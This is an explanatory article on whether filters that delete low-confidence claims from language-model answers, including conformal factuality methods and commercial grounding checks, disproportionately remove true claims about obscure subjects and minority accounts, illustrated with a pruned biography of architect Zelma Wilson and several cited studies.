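# Does pruning low-confidence content push AI answers toward majority and mainstream views?

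## What it means to remove low-confidence claims, and what would count as a mainstream bias

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns from its training text, a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents. Chatbots and the written summaries that now appear above search results run on such models. The models also produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One family of remedies leaves the model unchanged and scores each statement in its draft answer for how likely it is to be true, then deletes the low-scoring statements before anyone reads the answer.

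Removing low-confidence claims helps readers if most of the claims with low scores are false. But true claims could also score low when the training text seldom mentions their subject or when sources disagree about it. Removing those would shift answers toward what is already familiar. Few researchers have measured this shift directly, so much of the case for or against it is inferred from related work.

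A *claim* is a short statement in an answer that a person could check on its own. A *confidence score* is a number that estimates how likely a claim is to be true, and it may come from the model that wrote the answer or from a separate checking program. Scores are *calibrated* when they match accuracy, so that about 80% of claims scored 0.8 are true. *Pruning* means removing every claim that scores below a set *threshold*. Many systems also use *retrieval*, which means they fetch documents when a question is asked and give them to the model. In those systems, the score often measures how well the documents support a claim, so a true claim can score low because the documents don't mention it.

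### One biography, from draft to pruned answer

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), two computer scientists at Stanford, built a pruning system around OpenAI's GPT-4 and published some of its answers before and after pruning in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. One is a biography of Zelma Wilson, a Californian architect. GPT-4's five-sentence draft gave her dates as 1926 to 1996 and described her as a pioneer of solar energy and sustainable design, and as one of the first women to establish an architectural firm in California. It credited her with the Ojai City Hall and the Ventura County Government Center, and ended with her advocacy for women in architecture and her mentoring of younger colleagues.

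The system first splits a draft into small independent claims, about a dozen in this case, and scores each one. In the version that produced this example, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same request, and a claim scored higher the more of those answers supported it. Claims that scored below a threshold were removed. A statistical procedure set the threshold using answers that people had already checked, with the aim that at least 80% of pruned answers would contain no false claims. GPT-4 was then told to write an answer using only the remaining claims, and the result was one sentence: "Zelma Wilson was an American architect."

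Pruning removed an incorrect birth year for Wilson, who was born in 1918. It also removed two correct claims, that she died in 1996 and that she designed the Ojai City Hall. A reader of the pruned sentence can't tell that the draft contained anything else.

Pruning differs from abstention and hedging partly because the reader gets no sign that anything was removed. *Abstention* means giving no answer because confidence is too low, so the reader at least learns that the system declined. *Hedging* keeps the claim and attaches a doubt to it, as in "Wilson may have designed the Ojai City Hall". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, places expressions of uncertainty on the same spectrum as refusal. That is sensible for most purposes, but the distinction matters here because readers can still see a hedged claim but not a pruned one.

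Pruning becomes abstention when it removes every claim. In the final step, the model is instructed to reply that it does not know enough if no claims survive. Mohri and Hashimoto ran the system on a draft in which GPT-4 had described Luis Guillermo Rivera as a high jumper from Colombia. No part of that description survived, and the output expressed uncertainty and suggested trying a search engine.

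### Where such filters are in use

Several companies sell or run filters of this kind, though most of the filters do not prune. The closest to pruning is a correction feature in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which was still a preview as of May 2026. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on the company's blog, describes how it works. A detector flags sentences that the customer's own documents do not support, and a model compares each flagged sentence with those documents. The model rewrites the sentence to match any relevant material it finds, but if there is none, the sentence "may be filtered out completely". In an example from Microsoft's documentation, *Groundedness detection*, "The patient name is Kevin" becomes "The patient name is Jane" because the source names Jane.

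Google's cloud service scores sentences and leaves it to the developer to act on the scores. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the service treats each sentence as a single claim and gives no credit for partial truth. When checked against a passage about *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no supporting citation, although Winslet did star in the film. A developer who deleted unsupported sentences would lose the true half along with the false half. The Wilson draft similarly combines the claim that she opened her own practice, which she did in Ojai in 1967, with the separate claim that she was among the first women in California to do so. A coarse split would keep or delete both claims together.

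Amazon's version works on whole answers. A developer following AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* sets a threshold, such as 0.7, and the service blocks any response that scores lower against the supplied source. This is abstention, which Google's search engine also practices, for a far larger audience. Google tells users of AI Mode, its conversational search feature, that they may see a set of web links when confidence in an AI response is not high enough. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, Google describes a similar rule for the summaries above its search results, which are meant to appear where it has high confidence in their quality. Answers that pass do not seem to show how narrowly they passed. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, found in its review *Google Search* that both features presented right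 and wrong answers with the same confidence.

According to their makers' documentation, none of these products deletes individual claims because the model's own confidence in them is low. Companies may do this without announcing it, but the documented cases come from research, and all measurements of pruned answers come from experiments on fixed sets of questions, without live users.

Strict confidence thresholds can remove most claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tested six combinations of model and question set, with models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and set the threshold so that 95% of answers should contain only supported claims. Between 11% and 43% of claims remained. The share of questions that still received any answer ranged from 17%, for GPT-6 Luna on real search queries, to 60%, for the much older Llama 3.1 8B on trivia. These averages combine true and false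 claims and do not show which subjects lost the most.

### Three meanings of "mainstream"

The suspicion that pruning favors mainstream claims can mean at least three things. "Mainstream" may describe a claim that is common in the training text, one that most independent sources report, or one that most people believe. These often coincide, which is why one word usually serves for all three, but a claim can fit one description without fitting the others.

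Suppose a news agency reports that a ferry accident killed twelve people, and 300 websites reprint the story. The coastguard, the hospital and a local newspaper each independently count nine deaths. The training text then has 300 documents with the figure of twelve and three with the figure of nine, even though three of the four independent sources support nine.

The claim that Wilson designed the city hall is the reverse case. Sources on the subject offer no serious alternative, but the claim is rare in any large collection of text because few people have written about her. In the following sections, an *obscure subject* is one that, like Wilson, has few documents about it in the training text.

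How many people hold a view is a separate matter, and it depends on which people are counted. Nearly everyone in South Korea calls the water between Korea and Japan the East Sea, but English-language text mostly uses "Sea of Japan". A system trained largely on English text could treat "East Sea" as an oddity, even though it is the ordinary name for some fifty million people.

It is also easy to confuse "rare", "minority" and "false", the opposites of "mainstream". A claim is rare if it seldom appears in text. A *minority account* is a version of a fact that fewer sources report than a competing version, and a *minority view* is an opinion or interpretation that fewer people hold than its rivals. A claim is false if it doesn't match the facts. The theory that continents move was a minority view in the 1920s because most geologists rejected it, but it was widely discussed and its central claim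 was right. The claim that Napoleon was unusually short is very common but false. The Wilson draft contains a rare claim that is true (the city hall) and a rare claim that is false (the birth year), and a filter that responded only to rarity could not distinguish them.

Some scoring methods come close to building in this mistake. One prompt that Mohri and Hashimoto used asks GPT-4 to score its confidence in each claim, but reserves 0 for claims that are "very obscure or difficult for anyone to know", which, taken literally, defines the lowest score by rarity.

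### The test for bias

A filter is biased, in the sense used here, if it keeps a smaller share of the *true* claims for some group of subjects, sources or languages than for others. Removing more claims about obscure people than about famous ones does not by itself show this bias. Models make more mistakes about obscure people, so even a perfect filter would remove more claims about them.

Two quantities capture this. For any group of claims:

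**Retention of true claims** = true claims that survive pruning ÷ true claims in the draft

**Remaining error rate** = false claims that survive pruning ÷ all claims that survive pruning

Four claims in the Wilson draft are easy to check against the public record: her profession, her birth year, her death year and the city hall. Three are true, and one of those three survived pruning, so retention is one third. The error rate among the remaining claims is zero. Both figures come from a single answer, so they don't measure how often such losses occur.

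The count of removed claims is a poor guide, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A draft contains 100 claims about famous people, of which 90 are true, and 100 about obscure people, of which 50 are true. Two filters then remove the same number of claims from each group.

| Filter | Subjects | Claims removed | True claims kept | False claims kept | Retention of true claims | Remaining error rate |
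|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Famous | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| A | Obscure | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| B | Famous | 10 | 88 | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| B | Obscure | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% | 30% |

Filter B is biased in the sense used here, while Filter A is not. Filter B's answers about obscure people omit true claims and still contain more false ones, so a low retention rate does not necessarily make answers more accurate.

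Published studies do not always report these two quantities, and similar names can mislead. The "retention ratio" in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) is the share of all claims, true or false, that survive, and it is the same for filters A and B. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report the average share of true claims retained, which it calls "power". Its "false positive rate" is the share of false claims that survive, which differs from the remaining error rate. For filter B, the false positive rate would be 20% for famous subjects and 30% for obscure ones.

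Empty answers can also inflate factuality scores. Most of this research counts an answer as factual if it contains no false claim, so a filter can raise its score by deleting everything. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also calculated the score for non-empty answers alone, and in two cases only 78% and 72% of those were fully supported. Obscure subjects seem likely to produce more empty answers, though this needs measuring. If they do, the usual score would rise on the subjects where readers get the least information.

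The test counts every claim equally, so trivial claims that survive pruning make the result look better than it should. For example, one pruned answer from Mohri and Hashimoto begins "Donovan Mitchell, who is a person", before reporting his place in the basketball draft. The test also covers only claims that the model wrote. If a model has learned never to mention the Ojai City Hall, the filter has nothing to remove and the test misses the omission.

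Someone also has to decide which claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims by searching Google and counted those they could not verify as errors, along with the false ones. This rule probably changes little for well-documented subjects. For obscure ones, it can count true claims as errors, so a filter that deletes them appears to work correctly.

Opinions make this problem harder, because people may not agree on whether a minority view is true. The test can still apply to claims about who holds the view. For example, "Some geologists in the 1920s believed that continents move" was true regardless of whether the theory was correct, and a filter that deleted it but kept the majority's position would fail the test.

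## How confidence is measured, and when the measure rewards common statements

Whether a filter keeps a true claim about an obscure subject depends first on the score it uses. A filter that counted repeated answers removed the claim that Zelma Wilson designed the Ojai City Hall, but a filter using another score might have kept it. Some scores measure how predictable the words are or how the model replies to a question about the claim, while others are based on support found in documents. None measures truth directly, and a true but rarely stated claim can score low on each for different reasons.

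### Scores taken from one answer

The cheapest score is *token probability*. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a probability before choosing it. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a common formula for text whose m tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

**Token confidence** = exp((ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ) ÷ m)

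This confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.52, so one unexpected word can sharply lower a claim's score, and names and dates are often the unexpected words. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "born in 1879 in Ulm", which is true of Einstein but consists of unlikely words. The score also falls when a fact has several good wordings, because the model splits the probability among them.

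*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rarer facts get lower token probabilities. The researchers asked up to six older models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the model's answer. Among correct answers about films, rarer pairings got lower probabilities, but the correlations were modest, from 0.11 to 0.29. For songs they ranged from 0.01 to 0.18. The correlation was sometimes stronger among wrong answers, as with ChatGPT on songs, where it was 0.66. Depending on the topic, roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers named a person or place better known than the right one, although the typical wrong film director was more obscure than the right one.

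To compute *P(True)*, the system shows the model its own claim, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Unusual wording should affect this score less, because the model only has to judge the claim. The model might still favor "False" for a claim that was rare in its training data, but in tests, models have tended to favor "True". Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, favored "True" for 93.8% of claims. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many models gave scores near 1.0 on scientific questions, with no meaningful relation to correctness. A filter using such scores would delete few true claims about obscure subjects, but it would also delete few errors.

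*Stated confidence* is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. The number depends on the prompt. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt ties the lowest score to obscurity. Without an instruction like that, a true but rare claim scores low only if the model's own estimate happens to be lower for less familiar claims.

Confidence scores can also be too high for familiar wrong answers. In multiple-choice tests, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models' average confidence was 0.54 to 0.59 whether they picked a little-known option or a famous one. Their accuracy was 0.45 for little-known picks and 0.03 for famous ones. The tests probably exaggerate the accuracy gap because they use famous names as wrong options, but a confidence threshold would have treated both kinds of pick almost alike.

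### Counting repeated answers

The method that cut Wilson's biography to one sentence is called *frequency scoring*, a form of self-consistency. In the general form that *IUQ* (2026) gives:

**Frequency score** = repeated answers that support the claim ÷ all repeated answers

This formula counts silence as disagreement. Suppose the model writes 20 more biographies of Wilson. Fourteen omit the city hall's designer, five credit Wilson and one credits someone else. The frequency score is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes the claim. Yet of the six biographies that name a designer, five name Wilson, which is 0.83. The frequency score mixes what the model tends to answer when a subject comes up, loosely its belief, with how often it mentions the subject. Nearly every biography of Wilson will include her profession, but fewer may mention a particular building.

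Zhang and colleagues distinguished contradicting a claim from not mentioning it. They generated 20 further answers to each request and had another model mark whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. Their uncertainty score is the share of contradictions among the answers that took a position. They dropped the roughly 6% of claims that none of the 20 answers mentioned, whereas plain frequency scoring would have given those claims a score of zero.

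They also paid five people to check 2,000 of the remaining claims against outside sources. Deleting every claim with an uncertainty of 0.5 or more would have kept 96% of the true claims (calculated from their counts) and left an error rate of 8.6%. The loss is small, but it is an average over all subjects, and a score that counted silence against a claim would probably lose more. For biographies, average uncertainty was 0.48 for people with fewer than 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000. By the test in the previous section, this gap alone does not show bias.

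The researchers examined 45 true claims that had scored as uncertain. In 40 cases the repeated answers did conflict, so the low scores mostly reflected unstable answers rather than faults in the checking.

Asking about each claim directly could remove much of the penalty a claim receives when other answers don't mention it. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most uncertainty scores do not apply directly to single claims in long answers. One of its adaptations generates five questions per claim and averages the results. If the system asks "Who designed the Ojai City Hall?", the model has to name someone or decline.

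Models sometimes give stable answers about obscure facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) found that models repeated some answers more than 80% of the time, but that these answers did not hold up across related questions. These fragile answers tended to concern less popular facts, which suggests that a model can memorize an obscure fact and repeat it reliably without learning much related information.

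### Seven answers against three

Even if a claim loses no confidence when other samples omit it, it still loses confidence when most of them contradict it. Suppose a draft about the ferry accident from the previous section reports both death tolls. The system then prompts the model for the toll ten times, and seven of the answers are 12 and three are 9. The scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 deletes the 9. The scores depend only on the counts, so the result is the same whichever figure is correct.

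Sampling more answers doesn't solve this. If the model answers "nine" 30% of the time, at least five of ten answers will be "nine" by chance about 15% of the time. With 100 answers, "nine" would almost never reach half. The extra answers measure more precisely how often the model gives each figure, but they add no information about the ferry.

Human checks by Zhang and colleagues give a rough idea of how well such scores predict whether a claim is true. Claims supported by 60% to 80% of the answers that took a position were false 36% of the time. Claims supported by only 20% to 40% were true 27% of the time. Deleting the three-vote account is therefore usually right, but it removes a true claim in about a quarter of such cases.

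A fixed threshold can also delete an answer that a vote would keep. If three of ten answers say that Wilson was born in 1918 and the other seven each give a different year, a vote picks 1918, but a threshold of 0.5 deletes it. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) notes that agreement collapses as the number of possible answers grows. Dates and names have many possible wrong values, so a correct one can easily be the most common answer without reaching half.

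*Semantic entropy* also starts from repeated answers, but it first groups them by meaning so that differences in wording no longer count. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group:

**Semantic entropy** = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 bits for ten matching answers, 0.88 for the seven-to-three split, and 3.32 for ten different answers. It is calculated for the question as a whole, so both accounts, twelve and nine, get the same score. A filter that used only this score would keep both or drop both.

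### How the scores compare

Zhang and colleagues also tested several scores against the human judgments. Before any deletion, 18.6% of claims were false. The table shows the result of removing the 20% of claims that ranked as most doubtful under each score, with retention figures calculated from the error rates. A perfect score would have kept about 98% of the true claims.

| Score | Remaining error rate | Retention of true claims |
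|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 18.6% | 80% |
| P(True) | 16.8% | 82% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 82% |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 16.1% | 82% |
| Token entropy (how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens) | 15.2% | 83% |
| SpanUQ, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity | 10.5% | 88% |

Most of the simple scores did little better than random deletion. The comparison put P(True), stated confidence and repeated answers at a disadvantage. The researchers gave each whole answer one score and applied it to every claim in it, so these methods could not separate a true claim from a false one in the same answer.

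*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared confidence scores on two sets of short questions: general trivia, and PopQA, which ranges from famous to obscure subjects. It evaluated each score by the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is a coin toss. For GPT-4o, that chance rose from 0.65 on trivia to 0.77 on PopQA for the best score based on repeated answers, and from 0.68 to 0.80 for the best token-based score. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, both fell, from 0.81 to 0.67 and from 0.79 to 0.70. Including obscure subjects therefore did not always make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, perhaps because GPT-4o's remaining trivia errors were misconceptions that it repeated with confidence. These figures do not show how many true claims about obscure subjects would be kept, because a score can rank answers well within a question set and still put most true answers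 about those subjects below a single threshold used for all subjects.

### When the majority is wrong

When a model's answer is chosen by majority vote, a right answer can lose to a more common wrong one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open models and collected 16 answers to each. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, but the right answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. So in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, the model had produced the right answer at least once.

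Voting amplifies whichever answer is most common. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, one random answer has a 30% chance of being right, but a vote over many answers has almost none. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt performance on 56.6% of 198 hard science problems for one family of small models and 65.7% for another. Voting helps on easier questions, where the right answer is the most common, and *The Majority is not always right* (2025) acknowledges that it often yields reliable gains overall. The gain can be small, such as the 1.8 percentage points over the best single model in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*.

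Evidence beyond the vote count can recover some outvoted correct answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) examined the points where competing lines of reasoning diverged. On school mathematics, this recovered 65% of outvoted correct answers and preserved 97% of correct majorities. On competition problems, the figures were 82% and 92%. Ma and Zhang had models write programs to solve each problem, and overrode the vote when at least six of eight programs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones.

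These tests use problems with checkable solutions, and an outvoted calculation is not the same as a minority account. A program can't work out who designed a city hall, so there are fewer ways to recover a factual claim that has been outvoted. The right answer may also never be sampled. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined cases where models were confidently wrong and measured where the true answer ranked among possible next tokens. For obscure facts, the median rank was 16th for one model and 42nd for another. Between 19% and 35% of the true answers ranked below 100th, compared with less than 8.3% for common facts. Repeated sampling would seldom produce answers ranked so low.

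### When agreement is evidence of truth

The main argument for frequency scoring is that agreement is usually evidence that an answer is correct. If several people who have not spoken to each other give the same birth year for an obscure architect, they are probably right, because there are many wrong years and little reason to pick the same one.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, makes part of this exact for a choice between two answers. If an odd number n of voters are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

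**P(majority right)** = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k above n ÷ 2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. Fifteen voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 95% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. In this setting, agreement is therefore good evidence only when voters are right more often than not and their errors are largely independent. The first condition may not hold for obscure subjects, on which models are less accurate.

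Repeated answers from one model fail the second condition because they all draw on the same training. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement predicted correctness, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. But when at least 80% of the answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed on a science question, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the agreement came from the format of the test. After Ding shuffled the order of the options, a smaller version of GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 35% of 48 questions.

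Using several models helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time; random choice would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Shared training text is a likely cause, but the study did not measure it.

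In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model scored 90.5%. A vote among 15 models scored only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that voting can lock in wrong answers when errors are highly correlated.

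The ferry accident shows how this could work against a minority account. If ten models that learned from the 300 reprints all answer "twelve", their agreement adds little evidence beyond the agency's original count. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had learned from separate sources.

### Support from retrieved documents

In systems with retrieval, the score can come from an entailment checker, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another. One clear document can be enough to support the Ojai City Hall claim, even if the training text rarely mentions it. This score depends less than the others on how common a claim is, provided that the search finds the document.

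The method of combining evidence matters when documents disagree. Chen and colleagues tested a checker that reads the whole reference text at once and two that work sentence by sentence. One of the sentence-level checkers uses a conservative rule, which counts a claim as supported only if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. If the documents reported both ferry tolls, neither claim would count as supported. The other averages over all the sentences that support or contradict the claim, so seven reprints of the agency's figure would outweigh three independent counts, repeating the seven-to-three problem among the documents.

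In their tests, entailment checkers matched or beat scores from a language model, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the experiments assume that retrieval always supplies a text sufficient to answer the question, which seems least likely for obscure subjects.

The choice of checker also affects which claims survive. *Verify with Caution* (2025) compared two checkers with nearly equal accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%. On 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged as unsupported.

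## How the threshold is set, and what it removes from answers on famous and obscure subjects

The thresholds of 0.5 in the earlier examples were arbitrary. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, *conformal factuality*, derives the threshold from answers that have already been checked. It provides a mathematical guarantee about how many pruned answers contain a false claim, averaged over all questions. The guarantee can therefore hold even when answers about obscure subjects contain far more errors than the rest. Correcting that imbalance usually means deleting more from the answers about obscure subjects.

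### From checked answers to a threshold

The developer begins by choosing α, the share of pruned answers that may contain a false claim. With an α of 0.2, at least 80% of pruned answers should contain none. The threshold then comes from four steps:

1. Collect n questions like those that users will ask. The model answers them, and a program splits the answers into claims. These answers are the *calibration set*.
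2. Score each claim, and have people or a program label it true or false.
3. For each answer, find the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest one that removes all of its false claims. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
4. Sort these n values from lowest to highest, and use the one in position k as the threshold for all new answers.

**k** = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

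In an invented example, the calibration set has nine biographies. The five about famous people have lowest safe thresholds of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45. The other four are about obscure people, and theirs are 0.35, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. For an α of 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest of the nine values is 0.75.

A tenth biography also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it in advance. If the tenth comes from the same mix of questions as the other nine, its threshold is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, and in those cases a threshold of 0.75 removes every false claim. The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the new question could have swapped places with any question in the calibration set.

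Averaging over the nine biographies hides a difference between the famous and obscure ones. A threshold of 0.75 removes every false claim from all five famous biographies but leaves at least one false claim in one of the four obscure biographies. A threshold of 0.45 would be enough for the famous ones. The threshold also depends on the mix of calibration questions. If the developer had used only the five famous biographies, the threshold would have been 0.45, which removes every false claim from just one of the four obscure ones.

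The lowest safe threshold depends only on the highest-scoring false claim, however many true claims score below it. The guarantee would hold even for random scores, which Mohri and Hashimoto tested as a baseline, but with poor scores the method deletes more true claims.

### What the guarantee cost in deleted claims

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on 50 biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 competition mathematics problems, and labelled every claim by hand. Only about 25% of GPT-4's draft biographies were free of false claims, and pruning raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For the search questions, the share of error-free answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and pruning removed a quarter of the claims. The mathematics answers improved by about as much, with a tenth of the claims removed. Most biographies lost about half of their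 claims, so the one-sentence biography of Zelma Wilson was an unusually severe case.

To check the guarantee, they randomly split each set of 50 in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average closely matched the target, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A company that sets its threshold once from a small calibration set gets the equivalent of one split rather than the average.

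Mohri and Hashimoto had only five repeated answers to count, so many claims had the same score. They broke ties with GPT-4's stated confidence, using the prompt that reserves 0 for "very obscure" claims. When the threshold falls among tied claims, GPT-4's judgment of how obscure each one is can determine which ones are kept.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee for biographies, which required only 70% of the remaining claims to be true, but this saved few claims from removal. Fifty biographies are too few to usefully compare famous and obscure people, but they warned that factuality for any one domain or group of users could differ significantly from the target.

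### Popular and obscure people in 8,516 biographies

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) test that warning most directly in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write a short biography of each person. A language model then labelled each claim by comparing it with relevant Wikipedia passages. The confidence score was a frequency score based on five further biographies of the same person, with a point subtracted for each contradiction.

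The researchers grouped people by how many views their Wikipedia articles received in January 2023, from a million or more down to fewer than 100. They counted a pruned biography as acceptable if it contained at most three false claims. A stricter rule would have left little text, because the confidence scores were only weakly related to truth. When the researchers aimed for no false claims, they could seldom promise success more than half the time.

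In each of 200 trials, they set the threshold on 5,890 biographies and tested it on 2,500 others. With one threshold for everyone, reliability varied with popularity, and it was substantially lower for people who probably appear less often in the model's training text. They then let the threshold vary with v, the number of page views:

**Threshold for a person** = β₀ + β₁v + β₂v² + β₃v³

They fitted the four β values to make reliability about the same at every level of popularity. This worked, but the filter now kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

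This is good evidence for a trade-off. A single threshold left more errors in biographies of obscure people, and making those biographies as reliable as the others required deleting more from them. The size of the effect is less clear, because Cherian and colleagues show it in a chart and describe only its direction in words. The least-viewed group was also small, at about 130 people, or 1.5% of the biographies. The study also included only people with Wikipedia articles, which most obscure people don't have.

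The chart also counts all surviving claims, true and false together, so it does not show how many true claims were kept. However, if the scores stay the same, raising a threshold can remove claims but not restore them, and lowering it can restore claims but not remove them. Obscure people's biographies therefore kept no more true claims than before wherever the new threshold was higher, and popular people's biographies kept no fewer wherever it was lower. Equalizing reliability thus probably widened any gap in retention between the two groups. The chart cannot settle whether the single threshold had already produced a gap.

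### Fewer errors, and a smaller share of what remains

A single threshold can remove more true claims about obscure subjects than about famous ones and still leave more false ones, as Filter B did in the first section. Another invented example shows this, and what happens when separate thresholds even out the error rates. A draft about a famous subject has 18 true claims and 2 false ones, and a draft about an obscure subject has 10 of each. Claims about the obscure subject tend to score lower. A single threshold therefore keeps 90% of the true claims and 50% of the false claims about the famous subject, but 50% of the true claims and 20% of the false claims about the obscure one. The last row of the table uses a lower threshold for the famous subject and a higher one for the obscure subject, to give both about the same error rate. The numbers are averages over many such answers, so some are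 fractions.

| | Famous: true / false claims | Obscure: true / false claims | Error rate, famous | Error rate, obscure | Obscure subject's share of all true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 10% | 50% | 36% |
| One threshold | 16.2 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 6% | 29% | 24% |
| Separate thresholds | 17.1 / 1.5 | 3.5 / 0.3 | 8% | 8% | 17% |

With one threshold, the overall error rate falls from 30% to 12%, and the answer about the obscure subject becomes much more reliable than its draft. But that answer loses half of its true claims, while the answer about the famous subject loses a tenth. Separate thresholds remove most of the remaining errors about the obscure subject, but they also reduce its share of the true claims again.

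The example also supports pruning obscure subjects. The single threshold removes eight false claims about the obscure subject for five true ones, but only one false claim about the famous subject for 1.8 true ones. If a false claim does as much harm as a true claim does good, pruning improves the answer about the obscure subject and makes the answer about the famous one slightly worse. Someone who cares mainly about the accuracy of each answer could reasonably prune obscure subjects more heavily. The objection is that readers would learn less about those subjects, which matters more if they have nowhere else to look.

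### Separate thresholds and the data they need

A *group-specific threshold* comes from running the same procedure on one group at a time. In the example of nine biographies, the famous group would get a threshold of 0.45 and the obscure group 0.90, each with its own 80% guarantee.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested this idea on 8,541 people who appear in answers to Google search questions or in the accompanying Wikipedia articles. Two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, wrote biographies averaging 24 and 35 claims respectively. Liu and Wu sorted the people into 77 overlapping subgroups by region of nationality, sex or gender, involvement in sport, presence in a film database, and the number of facts recorded in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The number of facts was a rough measure of how much information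 about a person is available online.

The average guarantee held with a single threshold, but within subgroups the share of error-free biographies missed its target by as much as 10 percentage points on average in some tests. These misses were less closely tied to obscurity than Cherian and colleagues' results might suggest. When Liu and Wu used Mohri and Hashimoto's procedure with a target of 90%, the subgroups that gained most from separate thresholds had missed by only about three to four points, and several of them consisted of people with very many Wikidata facts. A variant that predicts a threshold from the pattern of scores in each answer did worse for people with few facts, missing by 5.6 points for Llama and 6.6 for Mistral. Adding group information reduced these misses to 1.7 and 1.2 points.

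These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the biographies were more or less reliable than promised. The people described may also be too well known to show the full effect of obscurity, since they all came from search questions or related articles, and Liu and Wu excluded any subgroup that made up less than 5% of the test set.

Obscurity mattered more clearly for the calibration of individual claims. Liu and Wu applied a standard correction, fitted to everyone together, to Llama's confidence scores from repeated answers. The corrected scores were off by about 1.5 percentage points overall, but by about 24 points for people from Europe and the Middle East with few Wikidata facts (square roots of the reported squared errors). A correction that included the subgroups reduced the 24-point error to about 8. For both models, the five subgroups that improved most were all made up of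 people with few recorded facts. Even after a developer has calibrated the scores on average, a claim scored 0.8 can therefore have a quite different chance of being correct for an obscure person than for a famous one.

Group-specific thresholds barely changed the average number of claims kept per biography. This is compatible with Cherian and colleagues' findings, because gains for popular people and losses for obscure people can cancel out in an average over everyone.

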